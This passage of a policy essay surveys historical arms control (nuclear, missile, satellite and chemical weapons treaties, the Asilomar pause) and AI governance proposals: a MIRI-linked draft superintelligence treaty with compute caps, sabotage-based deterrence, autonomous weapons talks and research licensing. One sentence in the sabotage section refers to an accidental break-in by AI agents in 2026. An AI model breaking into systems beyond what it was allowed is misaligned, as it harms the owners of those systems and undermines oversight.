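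Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure to bring the atomic bomb under international control overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. A conditional promise can reassure a side that prefers mutual restraint, but Stalin apparently preferred having his own bomb to a world where only the Americans knew how to make one.

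### Inspections that reveal too much

Monitoring targets premise 1, that someone will pursue the technology, by showing a government whether its rival is doing so. But inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can usually see much else too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI a theory of this problem by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They examined 24 kinds of military technology, splitting some into periods because the technology had changed, for a total of 29 cases.

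They rated each case on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily military use can be told apart from civilian use. When it is low, a treaty needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors learn more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 cases): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Inspections reveal too much, but states need few of them (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
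| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections, but can usually tolerate them (6 cases): nuclear materials, chemical weapons | A "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

Missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The Americans therefore demanded inspections of both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown much larger and still stood on open launch pads, while military missiles sat in underground silos. The United States could now tell them apart by satellite, so it dropped its demand for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

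Early satellites had narrow purposes that American intelligence could identify, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Politics might explain these outcomes better. Relations between the superpowers collapsed at the end of 1979, and a government that doesn't want a treaty can always complain that it would be hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe have a good answer for the first round of satellite talks. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while making little progress on satellites. This is only one comparison, but the politics were nearly the same for both. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology decides everything,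 and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can sign a treaty in the dead zone if they do without inspectors.

Nuclear inspections show why arms control is easier when a technology is narrow. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and the officials saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

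Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the difference between military and civilian versions may lie deep in the software, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest regulating what countries do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but other countries can then respond only after the harm is done.

Daley is a little more hopeful about training. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and special cooling. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every run above a certain size in advance, without having to cancel any. This would keep each country from racing against an imaginary rival, though it falls far short of restraint. He admits that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to declare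 its runs in advance.

He also warns of a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to limit what inspectors see, the limits leave doubts, and opponents of the treaty use those doubts to demand more inspections. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

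Daley proposes equipment that would report only whether a training run followed the rules, and would let the inspected country check what information leaves the building. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a determined government.

### Protective research under inspection

Premise 5 fails when a rival mistakes protective research for a weapons programme and responds with one of its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, makes that mistake less likely. Chemists who test gas masks, detectors and antidotes need small amounts of real nerve agent. The convention lets them make it for protection, medicine and other research, but with strict limits on the most dangerous chemicals:

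| Who | Limit |
|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year |
| Its one main small-scale facility | Reaction vessels of up to 100 litres each, and 500 litres altogether, counting those above 5 litres |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year |
| Any other facility, for medical, pharmaceutical or other non-protective research | 10 kg a year |

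Countries must declare all these facilities and open them to international inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are exempt, unless the work is protective. Members must also report on their protective programmes every year.

Limits on quantity make a country's intentions much less important. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas a country within the limits has at most one tonne. That is too little to fight a chemical war, whatever the country's chemists may secretly want. One tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, so the limit protects against armies more than against terrorists or assassins.

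Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a nerve agent from an undeclared programme, which Russia denies. These cases show that the convention cannot stop a determined government from keeping or making small amounts of chemical weapons.

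Defenders of the convention can reply that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. Britain's response to the Salisbury attack matters even more for the law of following-the-evil, because Britain spent more on chemical defence instead of going back to making chemical weapons to match its rival. It could do without them because it had nuclear weapons, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons.

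### The pause at Asilomar

Scientists who hold back may fear for their careers more than their safety, because a competitor could publish first. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues persuaded him to postpone the experiment. Two years later other Californian scientists found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many more laboratories could soon try such experiments.

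In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. The group had no power to enforce the pause, but no one is known to have broken it.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory and, for the more dangerous experiments, sealed laboratories. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous germs. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

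Several things made this pause easier to keep than restraint usually is. Few laboratories had the skills or materials, and their leaders knew one another, so anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results without damaging their reputation. Most of the money came from governments, which could withdraw it, and there was no product to sell yet. The pause lasted only about seven months, and because it applied to everyone, nobody fell far behind.

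That changed quickly, and by 1977 teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin. One in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe, then said it had destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. The rules still had enough force that the team felt it had to start again, but researchers in the race were already tempted to get around them.

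The seven-month delay was worth accepting to find out more, because nobody knew in 1974 whether the feared accidents would happen. Critics say that the scientists exaggerated the danger, and officials did relax the rules within a few years because there had been no such accidents. A more serious objection is that the meeting left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly enlarging its germ weapons programme, and a pause among scientists who want to publish cannot restrain people who work in secret for an army.

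AI companies raise money from investors and sell what they build, so they have more to lose from a pause than the biologists did. They can also keep their methods to themselves, which makes it harder for others to see whether they are keeping to a pause.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The boldest proposal for AI is meant to make premise 1 false for everyone at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky and Soares, and shares their view that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

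The agreement would cap the total number of calculations used to train a model at 10²⁴, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 top chips of the time, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

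The agreement also bans research that would make general AI more capable, which Scher and colleagues say they dislike but consider necessary. They estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² calculations would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ achieves now, and governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which they could do because, by the team's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

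Countries outside the agreement are the hardest problem, because one of them could build what the members had given up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer outsiders security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the work.

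The main objection is that governments don't want this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that leaders would agree if they understood there was even a 10% chance of human extinction. That is a reasonable answer to leaders who underestimate the danger, but not to those who have heard the argument and disagree. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

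Another objection is that a body which tracks chips and interviews researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse, since it could leave one company or a handful of people in control of superintelligence. Whether they are right depends on how likely superintelligence is, because the monitoring would happen even if superintelligence never arrived.

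The plan is also weaker now than when it was proposed. Its limits apply to training because it was designed for governments to act before anyone has an AI that can do much of the work of building the next one. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up that work, an agreement would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

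Zaidi and Dafoe point out another way AI differs from nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its power, so it can accept a limit. With AI, there is no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of consent. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect any state that seems close to dominating the others through AI to face sabotage. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and might eventually bomb its data centres. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and argue that it already describes the world because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

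If they are right, premise 3 is no longer convincing. A government does not have to match its rival, because it can prevent the rival's sole possession of superintelligence with fewer resources. It can also make this threat without a treaty.

The main objection is that a state would have to judge when its rival was getting too close to winning, and might be wrong. Suppose that losing the race would be five times as bad for the state as retaliation for sabotage. If sabotage always works, the state does better to strike once the chance that its rival is about to win exceeds 20%. If sabotage works only half the time, the chance has to exceed 40%. So as sabotage becomes more reliable, a state will act on weaker evidence and will more often attack a rival that was not about to win.

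The danger is greater because a data centre training a superintelligence looks much the same from outside as one running a chatbot, and a breakthrough in methods may not be visible at all. A rival could also move its computers underground or spread them over many sites. A government might mistake an accidental break-in by AI agents, like those of 2026, for the first act of sabotage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments can make the threats safer, as they did with nuclear weapons. They could tell one another which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and perhaps use inspections to show that a project is harmless. These precautions are sensible, but they require most of the cooperation the strategy was supposed to do without. Scher and colleagues fall back on disruption when cooperation fails, so the two proposals differ mostly over whether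 states first agree on what is forbidden. Such an agreement makes a threat much less likely to start a war by mistake.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, since 2014. The convention already has rules on mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) describes how that year's review conference failed to start treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others opposed them.

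Before the next review conference, in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules should be binding. The month before, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to begin negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains the background.

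The meeting ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker decision. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the 128 members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the decision a significant achievement that leaves a treaty possible. The Red Cross, however, regretted a missed opportunity.

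Campaigners could leave this forum and write a treaty with the countries that want one, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. In 2021 diplomats objected that a ban would achieve little if the countries making the weapons stayed out. Supporters reply that such treaties can make a weapon disreputable, so that even some countries that haven't joined use it less.

The landmine treaty offers evidence both for and against the law. Most countries gave up the weapon, although Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. The law predicts that reluctant countries won't hold back while a rival goes ahead, but these five had done so for years. Their decision to leave when the threat came close does fit the law. A treaty on autonomous weapons without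 the main military powers would probably hold among countries that don't expect to fight one of those powers soon.

### Licences for dangerous research

Liu would control researchers as well as weapons. He wants scientists in fields such as synthetic biology, gene editing and advanced AI to hold a licence from a national or international authority. Anyone who broke the rules would lose their licence and be barred for life from working or publishing in the field. Every paper, photograph or video about high-risk research would carry a code showing that its maker had a licence. Officials, with help from AI, would delete anything without a valid code. The same laws would apply worldwide.

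The main objection comes from Liu himself, who complains that existing rules cannot bind every laboratory. He counts 233 countries and regions with different laws, as well as the open sea and remote islands. He replies that the rules must therefore be global and severe. But this assumes that countries will cooperate, and the problem is hard because they don't. A country that suspects its rival of secret research will not want to take licences away from its own best scientists.

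Partial versions already exist. China banned He Jiankui from reproductive medicine for life after he edited embryos, but after leaving prison he opened a new gene-editing laboratory. The United States requires background checks for people who handle the most dangerous germs. Bruce Ivins had permission to work with anthrax, so if the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, approval did not prevent them. Such rules can still keep out careless people and leave a record for investigators. They work best against individuals whose own government wants to stop them, but the law of following-the-evil is mostly about governments that don't want to stop such work.

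Deleting unlicensed research would also make it harder for outsiders to find errors or expose a dangerous project. If scientists in one country stopped publishing, rivals might suspect a secret weapons programme, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals.

### Speeding up protection

The last proposal is to have defences ready first, since someone may build the dangerous technology. Its supporters call this differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. It is aimed at premise 3, because a rival's weapon matters less to people who can withstand it.

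Some protective work gives a rival little to fear and little dangerous knowledge to copy. Better ventilation and air filters would slow the spread of many germs, including ones that nobody has made yet, and the people who install them need never handle a dangerous virus. In the 1960s the United States fitted some nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code, which made accidental or unauthorised use less likely. American officials described the idea in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The locks did not make the weapons more powerful, so the United States lost nothing if its rival copied them.

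Critics object that people often can't separate protective research from dangerous research. Liu argues that once a discovery reaches the market, somebody will try every use of it, and that a result that looks beneficial to an army may look harmful to humanity. In AI, for example, researchers concerned about safety helped develop a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. The method made the models better behaved but also much more useful, which contributed to ChatGPT's success and the race that followed.

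Scher and colleagues add that some attacks may always be cheaper than defending against them, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, the period before defenders have repaired everything may be dangerous. They conclude that defensive technology cannot replace a halt to superintelligence.

Supporters can choose projects without classifying every technology as either protective or dangerous. They can ask whether the work requires the dangerous thing itself, and whether a rival who copied the result would become more threatening. An air filter raises neither concern. A vaccine usually doesn't either, though some vaccine research requires live germs. Making a bird flu virus more contagious to prepare for it raises both, and a government that pays for such work in the name of protection takes much the same risk as one that wants a weapon.
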